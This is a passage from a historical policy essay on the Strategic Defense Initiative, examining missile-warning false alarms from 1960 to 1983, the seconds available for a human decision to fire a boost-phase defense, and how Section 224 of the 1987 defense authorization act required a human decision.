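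The 40-second figure still matters to the senators' question because detection and tracking would use up most of such a short burn, and an interceptor rocket could not travel a useful distance in the seconds left. Taking the president out of the decision would not make a defense against such missiles work. Automation could help most against the slower-burning missiles that the Soviets already had, but those missiles also left room for a one-minute human decision, with some drawbacks.

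Members of Congress put a good deal of press criticism on the record. The index for 1984, the Congressional Record's *Weapons* (1984), lists about 20 articles and editorials on space weapons under June 12. Many concern antisatellite weapons, which the administration's critics and supporters were then debating, and others attack "Star Wars" directly, under titles such as "That Umbrella in Space Could Be Full of Holes." None of the titles in the year's list refers to computers or to the order to fire, though titles show little of what the articles contain.

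A State Department official's review of the literature a year later gave a similar picture. In *Star Wars*, a paper for the department's executive seminar, Caldwell (1985) reported that critics thought the defense would leak, that the Soviets could swamp it or fly under it, that it would cost enormous sums, and that it might provoke the arms race or even the attack it was meant to prevent. His summary does not mention the president's part in firing, so the issue raised in the committee exchange had not yet become a standard objection, at least as he saw the debate.

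Supporters responded to the critics' main objections. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had promoted orbiting interceptors before Reagan's speech, dismissed the scientists' group as "those Charles River boys who say it can't be done." Foelber (1984) warned in *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that a ban on space weapons would keep the United States from deploying the defense Reagan had in mind. Others pointed to the Soviet Union's own work on missile defense.

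They also had an answer to Caldwell's critics that could be used against Tsongas. A defense did not have to be perfect, they said, because three or four layers that were each 80 percent effective would let through 1 percent of the warheads or less. The arithmetic is right, since three such layers would let through 0.8 percent. But if one of the three is the boost-phase layer, it still has to fire in time. If it fires too late, the other two let through 4 percent, close to the share of missiles that the Union of Concerned Scientists thought could kill 60 million people.

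Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger defended the program before the National Press Club on May 1, 1984. Reuters (1984) reported his argument that opponents, including the Democratic presidential candidate Walter Mondale, could take away future presidents' option to make a decision of great importance to Americans. He meant the decision whether to have a defense, which he could promise to leave to a president without addressing who would decide to fire the weapons.

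Caldwell records the related argument that SDI was only research, and that the years it would take left time to examine every political implication before anyone deployed a weapon. This argument was reasonable about cost and relations with allies but less convincing about control, because Latham expected battle management to "dominate" the choice of weapons and wanted to use it to drive the program from the top down. An engineer choosing between a rocket and a laser, or deciding how many satellites to build, needs to know early whether the design must include a minute for a person to decide. The Pentagon had budgeted $99 million for battle management and systems analysis in the coming fiscal year, out of about $1.8 billion the administration wanted for the program.

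## 1979–1987: how an automatic defense might fire by mistake

At the April 1984 hearing, Biden had asked what might follow from an American mistake. Such a mistake could begin with a false warning. Between October 1979 and June 1980, a bad chip, misplaced test data, a falling rocket and a Soviet exercise each caused the existing missile warning system to show signs of an attack. Each time, officers recognized the error before anyone fired a weapon. A boost-phase defense would depend on similar satellites and computers, but people would have much less time to notice an error.

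Satellites in the warning system detected the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Cheyenne Mountain, which served three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command. Whenever a sensor picked up something unusual, duty officers held a "missile display conference." *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, lists 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980.

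Officers called another 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, because a detection might threaten North America. The rate rose from about one every five days to one every two or three days. If NORAD's commander still saw a possible threat, more senior people joined a threat assessment conference, which happened four times in those 18 months. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

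### Faulty equipment and test data

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, describes the next half hour. In less than two minutes the command ordered bomber crews to start their engines. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 more that had supposedly already landed. The duty officers suspected an error from the beginning, because the same displays showed nothing from the satellites and radars themselves. The bomber alert still lasted 33 minutes.

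Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gives only 3 minutes and 12 seconds for the same alert in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), but he may have been repeating an early press figure. Brown wrote within days of the event and for the president, so his timing is probably more accurate. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the takeoff was part of the procedure.

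Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a computer that passed NORAD's messages to the other posts. To check the lines, the computer constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip turned some of the zeros into 2s, and nothing in the system checked the messages for errors. Engineers then installed a program to detect the fault if it happened again. When it did, on June 6, the program failed to detect it, so bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the alert never reached a threat assessment conference.

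An earlier failure of the same computer, on May 28, lasted six seconds. It put 2,020 missiles on the Strategic Air Command's display, and officers dismissed it at once. A person could do little harm in six seconds, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought that SDI's computers might need only 5 to 10 seconds to go from a sensor's observation to an order to fire. The chip was on an outgoing line, so a defense that took its data straight from satellites would not have received the false digits, but a similar fault between the satellites and the weapons could have had the same effect.

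The alarm of November 9, 1979 was harder to dismiss because the false data described a realistic attack. Simulated missiles from a test appeared on the live displays, and ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Early reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, since test software had somehow fed the live display and NORAD could not reproduce the failure.

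Officers needed about six minutes to reject this alarm. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, they were skeptical from the start because tensions were low, and staff at the radar sites told them they saw no attack. A computer checking whether the data looked plausible would probably have accepted the data, since engineers had designed the test to look plausible.

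NORAD's repairs included a separate site for testing software, a new message format and better error checks, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. But GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers more than five years after the June 1980 alarms.

### Rockets, tests and sunlight

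Sensors that worked properly also caused false alarms. On October 5, 1960, Borning writes, the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying how the system should behave. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon reported a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, an aide to Carter's national security adviser, got a call about it at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes."

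In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. The launches were not unusual, Odom (1980) told his superior in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, but the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a threat assessment conference and ended it without acting against the missiles. Under the fourth-missile rule the Office of Technology Assessment later sketched, four launches within one minute would have been enough for the computers to open fire.

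The Soviet Union made perhaps 50 to 60 test launches a year, according to background notes published by the National Security Archive. Duty officers dismissed most of them quickly, largely because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless. A boost-phase defense could not rely on that, because it might have to fire before the missiles' destination was clear. Advance notice of tests would help only if the other side gave it and the defender accepted the risk that an attacker might also announce a test.

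The closest parallel to an automatic boost-phase defense came on September 26, 1983, at a Soviet satellite warning center. Its computers reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided within minutes that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. By his later account, he thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s, and Borning wrote in 1987 that he could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in this way.

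Petrov had data only from heat-detecting satellites, and radars could not have checked the warning until any missiles rose above the horizon. A boost-phase defense would be in the same position. Petrov took the small number of missiles as a sign of error, but the fourth-missile rule would have treated almost the same number as a reason to fire. Both inferences are defensible. A defense meant to stop an accidental launch has to react to small numbers, so it cannot also treat a small number as a sign of error.

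### Deception and damaged satellites

An enemy might also try to make the defense fire by launching cheap rockets from a missile field. The launch would look much like the first seconds of an attack, and each rocket could draw two interceptors under the sequence the Office of Technology Assessment described. If the real missiles followed soon afterward, the satellites overhead would have fewer interceptors left. A smaller test launch might reveal the defense's firing rule to the enemy. None of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 involved deception, so there is no record of how long officers would take to recognize it. They could ask whether a crisis was under way and whether the launch made sense, but answering those questions takes minutes.

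Encryption can stop an enemy from forging an order to fire, but it does not protect against a decoy rocket, which gives off real heat that the satellites would detect correctly. False alarms could also weaken the response to a real attack. Brown worried that officers might ignore a genuine warning after repeated errors, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers of June 1980 could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

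The loss of the defense's own satellites could also be mistaken for the start of an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that Soviet ground-launched nuclear antisatellite weapons would significantly threaten every stage of the planned SDI system. Destroying the defense could therefore be a sensible first move in a war, and a commander who lost several satellites at once would have reason to expect missiles next. But debris, a design fault or a bad software update could disable several satellites too, and engineers would have little data from a dead satellite to determine the cause.

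A rule could respond to such losses without opening fire, for instance by lowering the number of missile launches needed to trigger the defense from four to one. An ordinary space launch in the next few minutes would then trigger it, so two harmless events could together cause a mistake that neither would have caused alone.

### What a mistaken shot would hit

A non-nuclear interceptor fired at the phantom missiles of June 1980 would have had nothing to hit. The mistake would have used up some interceptors and left a gap in the defense, and Soviet officers might have seen hundreds of American rockets ignite above their territory.

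If the defense mistook a peaceful space launch for an attack, it would have a real rocket to hit. An interceptor would destroy the rocket and its satellite, and the wreckage would fall somewhere along the flight path, possibly on a third country. A Soviet crewed launch carried up to three people. Ground controllers would at first know only that their rocket had failed, but tracking data could soon show that an American weapon had struck it. They would then have to decide whether the United States had made a mistake or had started to attack objects in space. Exempting known space centers from the defense would avoid many such accidents but would give an attacker safe places to launch from.

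An operator might also have a few minutes to correct the error, and could in principle use the in-flight course corrections to steer the interceptors away. The operator would have to identify a civilian launch within the interceptor's flight time, which is at most about three minutes against a slow-burning missile. The operator could not count on this correction if the original fault was in the communications.

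### The X-ray laser

The nuclear-pumped X-ray laser was a proposed weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power beams of X-rays, each aimed at a different missile. The explosion would destroy the laser as it fired. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and planners considered a "pop-up" version that a submarine would launch when satellites detected an attack. The laser would have to climb high enough to have a clear line to the missiles before their engines stopped.

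The height depends on distance, because the Earth's curve and the air both block the beam. Suppose that the missile reaches 200 km when its engines stop and that the beam has to stay at least 100 km above the ground:

height = 6,471 km ÷ cos(distance ÷ 6,371 km − 0.175) − 6,371 km

The angle is in radians, 6,371 km is the Earth's radius, and 0.175 allows for the height of the missile. For a missile that burns for 240 seconds, with 60 seconds for detection and tracking, the laser would need these speeds on the way up:

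| Distance from submarine to missile | Height needed | Average climb, no decision time | Average climb, 60 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | about 160 km | 0.9 km/s | 1.4 km/s |
| 3,000 km | about 400 km | 2.2 km/s | 3.3 km/s |
| 4,000 km | about 830 km | 4.6 km/s | 6.9 km/s |

A rocket that accelerates steadily from rest ends at twice its average speed. At 4,000 km, the rocket would need a final speed of almost 14 km/s to allow a minute of deliberation, more than enough to escape the Earth's gravity. At 2,000 km, a minute looks feasible, but the submarine would have to patrol closer to the Soviet Union.

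A president might launch the laser first and decide during the climb whether to detonate it. According to Borning, the physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a similar plan for retaliation, in which the United States would launch about 50 unarmed missiles on warning of an attack and arm them later by coded command. Borning objected that Soviet officers would see 50 missiles coming and might launch their own. The pop-up laser has the same problem, because Soviet officers could not quickly tell whether a rocket rising from an American submarine carried a defensive weapon or a warhead aimed at Moscow.

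Detonating the laser by mistake would be worse, because its bomb would explode even if there were no target. Borning recalls a 1962 nuclear test in the Pacific that made streetlights fail in Hawaii, 800 miles away. Such an explosion could disrupt communications and electronics when both governments most needed to find out what had happened. Using a pop-up laser would therefore mean deciding to launch a nuclear weapon at almost the first sign of an attack, when the evidence would be weakest. An orbiting interceptor would need an equally fast decision, but firing it by mistake might waste only some hardware.

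### Two automatic defenses

If both countries had defenses in orbit, each could also threaten the other's satellites. Bella (1987), in *Ballistic Missile Defense and the Possibility of Catastrophic Mistakes*, warned that a mistake could set off "rapidly expanding exchanges" between the two systems. The Office of Technology Assessment said this situation could make it very valuable to strike the other side's defenses first, and found that SDI's managers and contractors had not seriously studied the situation.

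A toy example shows why the speed matters. Suppose that a fault costs one side a satellite, and that each side's computers destroy two enemy satellites for every one lost. If each response takes 30 seconds, the tenth response comes five minutes after the first loss and destroys 1,024 satellites. If an officer recognizes the problem and shuts down one system after two minutes, the two sides have already lost 31 satellites. If the computers instead destroyed one satellite for every two lost, the exchange would stop almost at once. Delaying each response would also help, but a country that feared losing its defense in the first minutes of a war would be reluctant to wait.

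People already worried about a slower version of this. In June 1980, a Soviet officer could have seen American bombers preparing to take off, put Soviet forces on alert and alarmed the Americans in turn. The Pentagon said it had seen no rise in Soviet readiness. When a reporter asked about the danger of such an escalation, Assistant Defense Secretary Thomas Ross answered, "I'm going to duck that question." After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

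### The critics and the reply

Borning, who worked with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, thought SDI could fail by missing an attack or by firing on a false alarm. He thought it would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, leaving national leaders virtually no chance to decide. His main argument concerned situations that nobody could foresee. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification, and Smith (1985), in a paper for a physicians' symposium on unintentional nuclear war, reported such proofs for small operating systems and compilers. But a proof would not have prevented the 1960 false alarm, because the warning system's specification did not account for the moon.

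Herbert Lin's *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985), an MIT working paper, replaced a draft whose title had asked whether military software was "an insoluble problem". Later that year, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, in Scientific American, presented his view that reliable software for such a defense might be impossible to develop. If so, the software could miss a real attack or fire when there was none, and which error was more common would depend on how its designers set the threshold for firing.

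The strongest reply is that firing a defense by mistake would kill far fewer people than launching missiles by mistake. Borning accepted this about the firing itself, but thought the real danger was that a defense tied to the rest of the strategic forces could trigger other responses. The disagreement therefore depends on how often a mistaken firing would lead to war. The Union of Concerned Scientists had estimated that even a small share of the Soviet arsenal could kill up to 60 million people. If the mistaken firing killed a crew of three, the expected deaths from war at that toll would be higher unless the firing added less than about a one in 20 million chance of war, and nobody could support so low an estimate.

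That calculation does not defeat the reply, because the reply compares the defense with nuclear missiles. If one mistaken firing in a thousand led to a full nuclear war, a mistaken firing would be about a thousand times less harmful, on average, than a mistaken launch certain to cause one. The advantage would disappear if the defense made a thousand times as many mistakes. A defense that fires automatically could plausibly err much more often than missile crews who have to wait for an order, so the reply needs evidence about how often mistakes would happen as well as how much harm they would do.

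As a safeguard, SDI director James Abrahamson proposed to Congress that important parts of the system be put under automatic control only in a crisis. Borning reasonably called a crisis "the worst possible time" for an accident, but the restriction would make accidents rarer. If a defense under permanent automatic control would fire by mistake once in ten years, and crises took up two weeks in each decade, limiting automatic control to crises would reduce the rate to about once in 2,600 years. This limited use could not be more dangerous than permanent automatic control, which would also operate during crises.

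But the error rate would probably rise in a crisis, because more aircraft and missiles would be moving and operators would be using procedures they had never tried under that pressure. Borning cites the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis, when American headquarters received four alarming reports about Soviet activity. One report was of unidentified jets over Turkey, which turned out to be swans. The other three also had innocent explanations. Officers who doubted the data in November 1979 might have believed it during a confrontation. Switching the defense to automatic could also alarm the Soviet Union.

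### When two sensors agree

The warning system's main protection was that satellites and radars detect different things, so a single fault was unlikely to fool both. Suppose that each of two channels gives one convincing false alarm in ten years, and that the alarms are independent. The rate at which both give one within five minutes of each other is:

2 × 0.1 per year × 0.1 per year × 5 minutes

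Five minutes is about 0.0000095 of a year, so false alarms in the two channels would coincide by chance about twice in 10 million years. If 1 percent of one channel's false alarms have a cause that also affects the other, a shared false alarm would occur once in 1,000 years, roughly 5,000 times more often than a chance coincidence. Borning gives an example of why shared causes matter. In 1975 a single cable fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems that engineers had installed as backups for one another.

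Boost-phase defense makes it harder to have two independent warning channels. By Borning's figures, early warning radars would detect a Soviet intercontinental missile within about 15 minutes of launch, long after its engines had stopped. The second channel would therefore probably have to be another infrared satellite, which might detect the same sunlight reflected from clouds. Different viewing angles would help with sunlight but not with a peaceful launch, since both satellites would correctly detect a burning rocket. If 10 percent of false alarms had a common cause, both satellites would give the same false alarm about once a century.

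Testing could not establish the lower rates. Engineers could run a defense for years without letting it fire and count how often it would have done so. This would expose common errors, such as false alarms caused by the moon. But ten years without a false activation would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate was below about one in three years. It would also be little evidence of the rate during a crisis, since those ten years might not include one.

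Requiring agreement also makes the defense more likely to miss a real attack. Suppose that each channel recognizes one in time 95 percent of the time:

| Rule for firing | Real attacks missed | False activations, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel is enough | 1 in 400 | 1 in 5 years |
| Both channels must agree | about 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million years |
| Any two of three must agree | about 1 in 140 | 1 in 1.8 million years |

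A third channel seems to solve most of the problem, but only if it is also independent. If each pair of channels shared causes at the 1 percent rate, a false activation would occur about once in 330 years. Waiting for the channels to agree also takes seconds and reduces the interceptors' reach, so the share of missed attacks would be higher than the table shows.

The warning system's operators faced the same choice over sensitivity. Hart and Goldwater called it "a continuing problem" to set the satellites to detect every launch without overwhelming officers with irrelevant detections. Before June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. After that, in most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. The command could accept false alarms under the earlier rule because a crew that started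 its engines by mistake could turn them off again.

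## 1984–1988: promises of human control and the law that required it

Abrahamson's proposal to put important parts of the defense under automatic control only in a crisis did not specify what people would do once the computers had that control. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office he directed, came to describe its design as having a "man in the loop," which could mean that a person raised the system's readiness, released the whole defense, approved each shot, or stopped the firing. SDIO was specific about people's role in raising readiness but vague about their role in releasing the defense, and it gave approval of each shot to computers. In December 1987 Congress passed a law that dealt with releasing the defense.

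### What SDIO promised

SDIO's early accounts of its work concentrated on hardware. *SDI: A Technical Progress Report* (1985), which the office sent to the secretary of defense that June, listed battle management as one of three main research areas, along with weapons and surveillance. It described a network of small computers that kept working when some of them failed, and a project that used artificial intelligence to help programmers write large, trustworthy programs faster. The report did not say who would decide to fire, and the only decision it assigned to the nation's leaders was whether to develop and deploy a defense, which a future president and Congress might face in the early 1990s.

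Supporters answered the fear of accidental firing mainly by defending the software. At a Senate hearing in October 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Limits 'Star Wars,' Pentagon Says*, three leading computer scientists disputed the claim that software errors, such as the accidental firing of a weapon, could set off a full nuclear response. Their argument did not include a human check, though one would matter less if they were right.

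In a written statement to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on December 5, 1985, mostly about allied participation, Abrahamson said that defenses could also protect against accidental launches or a launch by some future irrational leader. That goal partly conflicts with allowing automatic control only in a crisis, because either kind of launch could come without one. Outside a crisis, people would have only a minute or two to authorize the boost-phase layer to fire before it missed its chance to hit the missile. Ground-based interceptors could still attack a single missile's warheads later in the half-hour flight, though by then the missile would have released any decoys.

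Congress had required yearly reports on the program since the 1985 defense authorization. In the covering letter to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986), Secretary Weinberger defended his request for $4.8 billion.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense System Architecture*, an interim report sent to the appropriations committees in January 1988, gave the most detailed official account of human control. It described a first-phase system with two layers: space-based interceptors for the boost and post-boost phases, and ground-launched rockets for late midcourse. Commanders would keep both under "positive man-in-the-loop" control from command centers in the United States. In military usage, positive control ordinarily means that a weapon does nothing until it receives an order. A commander in chief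 for strategic defense would run the system and answer to the National Command Authorities (the president and the secretary of defense).

The commander's clearest power was to raise readiness. In a period of tension, he could switch on more satellites, activate interceptors or move them to better positions, and launch extra sensors on rockets. SDIO wanted to be able to do some of this openly, with a warning to the Soviets, to show that the United States was willing to use the defense.

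SDIO was less clear about weapons release. Describing the later phases of the system, it wrote that the commander could apply rules of engagement to prepare the defense and then "seek employment authority." This implies that he would need permission from someone above him, presumably the president or the secretary of defense. SDIO did not say how long the request might take, or what the defense would do if nobody answered. The report's chapter on unresolved issues had ten sections, including ones on survivability, cost, readiness and security, but none of the headings mentions the time available for a decision.

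Nobody would approve individual shots. Computers on the interceptors' carrier satellites would choose targets based on the nature of the attack and "the operational mode selected." SDIO did not list the modes, so Congress could not tell from this whether any of them would let the computers open fire on their own. The account of wartime operations also does not describe anyone stopping the firing once it had begun.

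A year later, a defense consultant gave the plainest version of this promise in the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989). He wrote that the Pentagon had no intention of letting computers activate the system and that a human commander would have to authorize it to open fire. He also went beyond earlier assurances by saying that the commander could override the computers to shut it down. But he was a supporter of the system, and he cited no Pentagon document for these claims.

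The same consultant proposed testing the computers with simulated attacks, arguing that a program cannot tell whether its data are real. This is a sensible way to test software, but something similar happened by accident in November 1979, when simulated missiles appeared on live warning displays. That accident is one reason a person outside the computers should hold the power to start or stop the firing.

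### Where a person could intervene

The Office of Technology Assessment delivered a classified version of its SDI study to Congress at the end of August 1987, three months before the new law, and released the public version in May 1988. The study found that designers were considering four points at which a person might intervene.

People would have the most time, minutes or hours, when deciding whether to move the system from peacetime to alert. They could also use information from outside the defense, whereas the computers would depend on the defense's own sensors once the battle started.

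For the release of weapons, the Office put the period between the first detection of a launch and the last useful moment to fire the space-based interceptors at "a few minutes at most." It did not give a figure in seconds. The example used earlier for an interceptor flying at 6 km/s can give a rough idea. With 60 seconds for detection and tracking, the last useful moment comes 180 seconds later against a missile that burns for 240 seconds, and 120 seconds later against one that burns for 180. Those limits apply only to a satellite right next to the missile's path. More distant satellites drop out earlier, so the defense shrinks while the official thinks:

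| Time taken to decide | Satellites still within reach, 240 s burn | Satellites still within reach, 180 s burn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 100% |
| 15 s | 84% | 77% |
| 30 s | 69% | 56% |
| 60 s | 44% | 25% |
| 90 s | 25% | 6% |
| 120 s | 11% | 0% |

The percentages again follow from the square of each satellite's reach. They leave out the time an interceptor needs to accelerate, so the real losses would probably be larger. The table shows no single deadline for a decision. Against the slower missile, most of the defense remains if an official takes 15 seconds to decide, and some remains even after a minute.

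The Office concluded that people could control the release only if they watched the system continuously once it reached its highest alert. It also concluded that repeated human intervention in the firing would probably reduce the defense's effectiveness unacceptably. It considered an occasional further approval possible, for example when the defense began using a new type of weapon during the battle. If the defense first used particle beams in midcourse, a person might have to authorize them, which would reduce performance somewhat.

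Another possible role for the operator was to notice a malfunction and order the computers to switch to a back-up method of calculation. The Office was doubtful, because the fault would probably have to be gross for anyone to see it in time, such as interceptors failing to fire or flying in obviously wrong directions. Designers rarely build such a switch into existing systems, because operators cannot interpret the situation fast enough and because changing methods in the middle of a computation is hard to program. The switch would help if an enemy had badly deceived the computers and the operator quickly recognized it, but the operator might be mistaken.

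Finally, a commander could choose tactics for the last layer of the defense. The earlier phases would last 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for him to read reports on how they had gone and choose among plans that others had written beforehand. Once the warheads began to reenter the atmosphere, he would probably be unable to change his choice.

Each of these roles complicates the system. The computers need more software to present the battle in a form that a person can grasp, and to accept and confirm commands. The human also needs a fast, secure link to the battle management computers, some of which would be in orbit. Even an operator stationed in space might have to call someone on the ground for permission. The Office therefore treated human control as something to trade off against other qualities, including reliability, and did not assume that adding a person would make the system safer.

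### The price of releasing the defense early

A person could decide before any missile is launched, which would keep a human decision without losing those seconds. Abrahamson's proposal amounts to this, since someone would have to declare the crisis and switch the system over. SDIO's 1988 report can be read the same way. It suggested that the commander could obtain authority in time to bring the defense's firepower to bear "prior to an obvious attack," though that might mean only that the weapons would be ready.

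An early release puts the full constellation within reach at the moment of attack and gives the person who orders it hours to consult others. The drawback depends partly on what the United States has built. If planners count on early release, they may buy only enough satellites for a defense that never waits. If an attack then comes without a preceding crisis and an official takes a minute to decide, the defense has 44 percent of the satellites it needs within reach of the slower missiles and 25 percent within reach of the faster ones. Avoiding that loss means buying 2.25 times as many satellites for the slower missiles or four times as many for the faster ones. A president with the smaller constellation is under pressure to release it at the first sign of tension, or to let it fire automatically all the time.

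Limited funding made the smaller constellation attractive. In 1987 the House voted 219 to 199 to give the program $3.1 billion of the $5.8 billion Reagan wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Halve ‘Star Wars’ Funds*.

Early release also means that computers evaluate every launch during the release. In 1984 Latham gave a rate of about 500 launches a year. At that rate, a defense released for two weeks would observe about 19 ordinary launches if none were postponed. A rule that ignores single launches would exclude most of them, but not a military exercise with several missiles, and a crisis is a likely time for such an exercise. The United States could reduce the danger by telling the Soviet Union that the defense was active, so that Soviet commanders could delay their tests.

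Soviet officers might read an announced release as preparation for an American first strike, because a limited defense works better against the few missiles that survive such a strike than against a full attack. SDIO also planned to coordinate the defense with the offensive forces, choosing the defense's mode "to support responsive offensive actions." But it expected open measures of this kind to deter. Either reaction seems possible, and which one occurred might depend on what American bombers and submarines were doing at the time.

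The release also has to end. If the order stays in force until a commander ends it, he may hesitate to cancel it while Soviet forces are still on alert, and a two-week release could last two months. An order that expires after some hours would force officials to reconsider, but it might expire at a bad moment. SDIO's report did not discuss how long a release should last, though it argued that a working defense would make it safer for other forces to stand down.

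A less drastic measure would be to raise readiness but still require a person to authorize firing. During a crisis, the president or a delegate could stay on an open line with the command center, already briefed and watching the same display. If that cut the decision from 60 seconds to 15, the defense would have 84 percent of its satellites within reach of slow-burning missiles, or 77 percent for faster ones. Most of the benefit of early release would remain, and no computer could open fire alone. The arrangement would be hard to sustain for weeks and, like Abrahamson's proposal, would be useless against a surprise attack.

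### Section 224

On December 4, 1987, Reagan signed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987). Section 224, titled "SDI architecture to require human decision making," prohibits federal agencies from supporting the development of command and control systems that would let a boost-phase or post-boost defense open fire without a human decision.

In that year's debate over SDI, members of Congress argued more about money and tests in space. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes for 'Star Wars' Curbs* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 12 to 8 for an amendment by Carl Levin and the committee's chairman, Sam Nunn, that banned space tests of lasers, particle beams and collision weapons without congressional approval. In the final act, section 224 comes just before a section on developing and testing antimissile systems and another titled as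 a prohibition on deploying one unless authorized.

The act does not identify who proposed section 224 or give reasons for it, although section 227, in the same part of the law, opens with a list of findings to support a research center for SDI. Section 224 has no findings or definitions, so readers have to infer its purpose from its wording and the debate that preceded it. The general aim is fairly clear from that debate, because critics had objected since the Tsongas and Biden exchange of 1984 that a boost-phase defense would leave the decision to fire to computers.

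The following month, SDIO promised Congress "positive man-in-the-loop" control. The promise may not have been a reply to Section 224, which did not require one. SDIO made it in a report prepared under a different law, a military construction appropriations act, and may have settled on the phrase earlier.

In May 1988, five months after section 224 became law, the Office of Technology Assessment published the example in which computers launch interceptors on detecting a fourth missile. The Office was only illustrating how a system might work, but the most natural reading of section 224 is that it barred any federal agency from developing a system that followed this rule.

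### What the words allow

Congress applied the ban to every federal agency. A ban on the Pentagon alone would have left gaps, because SDI also relied on the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories and worked with NASA. Agencies may not "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" the prohibited development. "Plan for" covers designs on paper, but it probably does not stop an analyst from calculating what automatic activation would gain, because that calculation is not a plan to develop anything.

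The ban applies to the development of "command and control systems," not to the weapons themselves. An agency could develop an interceptor that steers itself to a target, as long as the system that lets it begin firing required a human decision. The same would apply to a later interceptor that chose its own target after release, as the Brilliant Pebbles interceptors would. Because the ban covers what a system "would permit," a promise never to use an automatic mode would not be enough if the mode existed and could open fire by itself.

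Congress limited the section to the boost and post-boost phases. It may have thought these were the only phases too short for a person to make the decision, or it may have been responding to critics' objection. SDIO intended to use the same space-based interceptors in midcourse, so the law would require a human decision before an interceptor attacked a missile's bus, but not before it attacked a warhead the bus had released a minute earlier. A single system would probably control both attacks, and designers would have little reason to give it two rules.

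Self-defense is a more serious gap. The satellites would have to protect themselves against antisatellite rockets. In the Office of Technology Assessment's sequence for that battle, computers picked the nearest interceptor and sent it to attack, and the Office gave no example of anyone authorizing this. Section 224 covers defense "against ballistic missile threats," so an agency could argue that it does not apply to a rocket aimed at a satellite. But the Office also thought that the Soviets could adapt ballistic missiles to attack satellites, and in the first minutes after launch a rocket heading for a satellite may look much like one heading for an American city. Computers with permission to protect the satellites might therefore start firing on ballistic missiles without the human decision that the section requires.

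The section governs systems that "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire." A low-power laser that only measures or tracks a target falls outside it. Launching an X-ray laser from a submarine arguably does too, if the weapon cannot detonate until a person approves. On that reading, computers could launch the rocket, and the president could decide during its climb whether to detonate the weapon.

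"Initiate" also suggests that the law concerns the decision to start firing, which would let one release cover thousands of shots. The subject of the verb, "such strategic defenses," fits this reading because it describes a defense opening fire as a whole. Someone could argue instead that each interceptor launched at a new missile initiates fire again, so that a person must approve each launch. But that reading would have outlawed any practical boost-phase defense against a large attack, since nobody could approve hundreds of launches in a minute. Congress was funding research on such a defense in the same act, so it seems unlikely that it meant to prohibit the defense without saying so.

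Section 224 requires an "affirmative" decision, so a design that fires unless someone objects would not comply. A human must therefore be in the loop for the decision to open fire, but after that the operators could be on the loop or have no part at all. The section also does not require that anyone be able to stop the defense, a surprising omission given how much of the earlier debate was about mistakes.

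The section is less clear about whether an order given hours ahead would count, because it sets no time for the decision. A commander who orders the system to engage any mass launch from Soviet missile fields before noon tomorrow has made an affirmative decision and specified what the defense may do. Congress could easily have required the decision to follow the detection of an attack, but it did not.

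However, an order given in advance may not satisfy the section, which allows fire only "by" a human decision. Under such an order, the computers' finding that a mass launch has occurred starts the firing, and the commander has decided only to let them make that finding. If an order given 12 hours ahead is good enough, it is hard to see why one given 12 months ahead is not. The section would then prevent nothing, because a president could sign a standing authorization on the day the system entered service.

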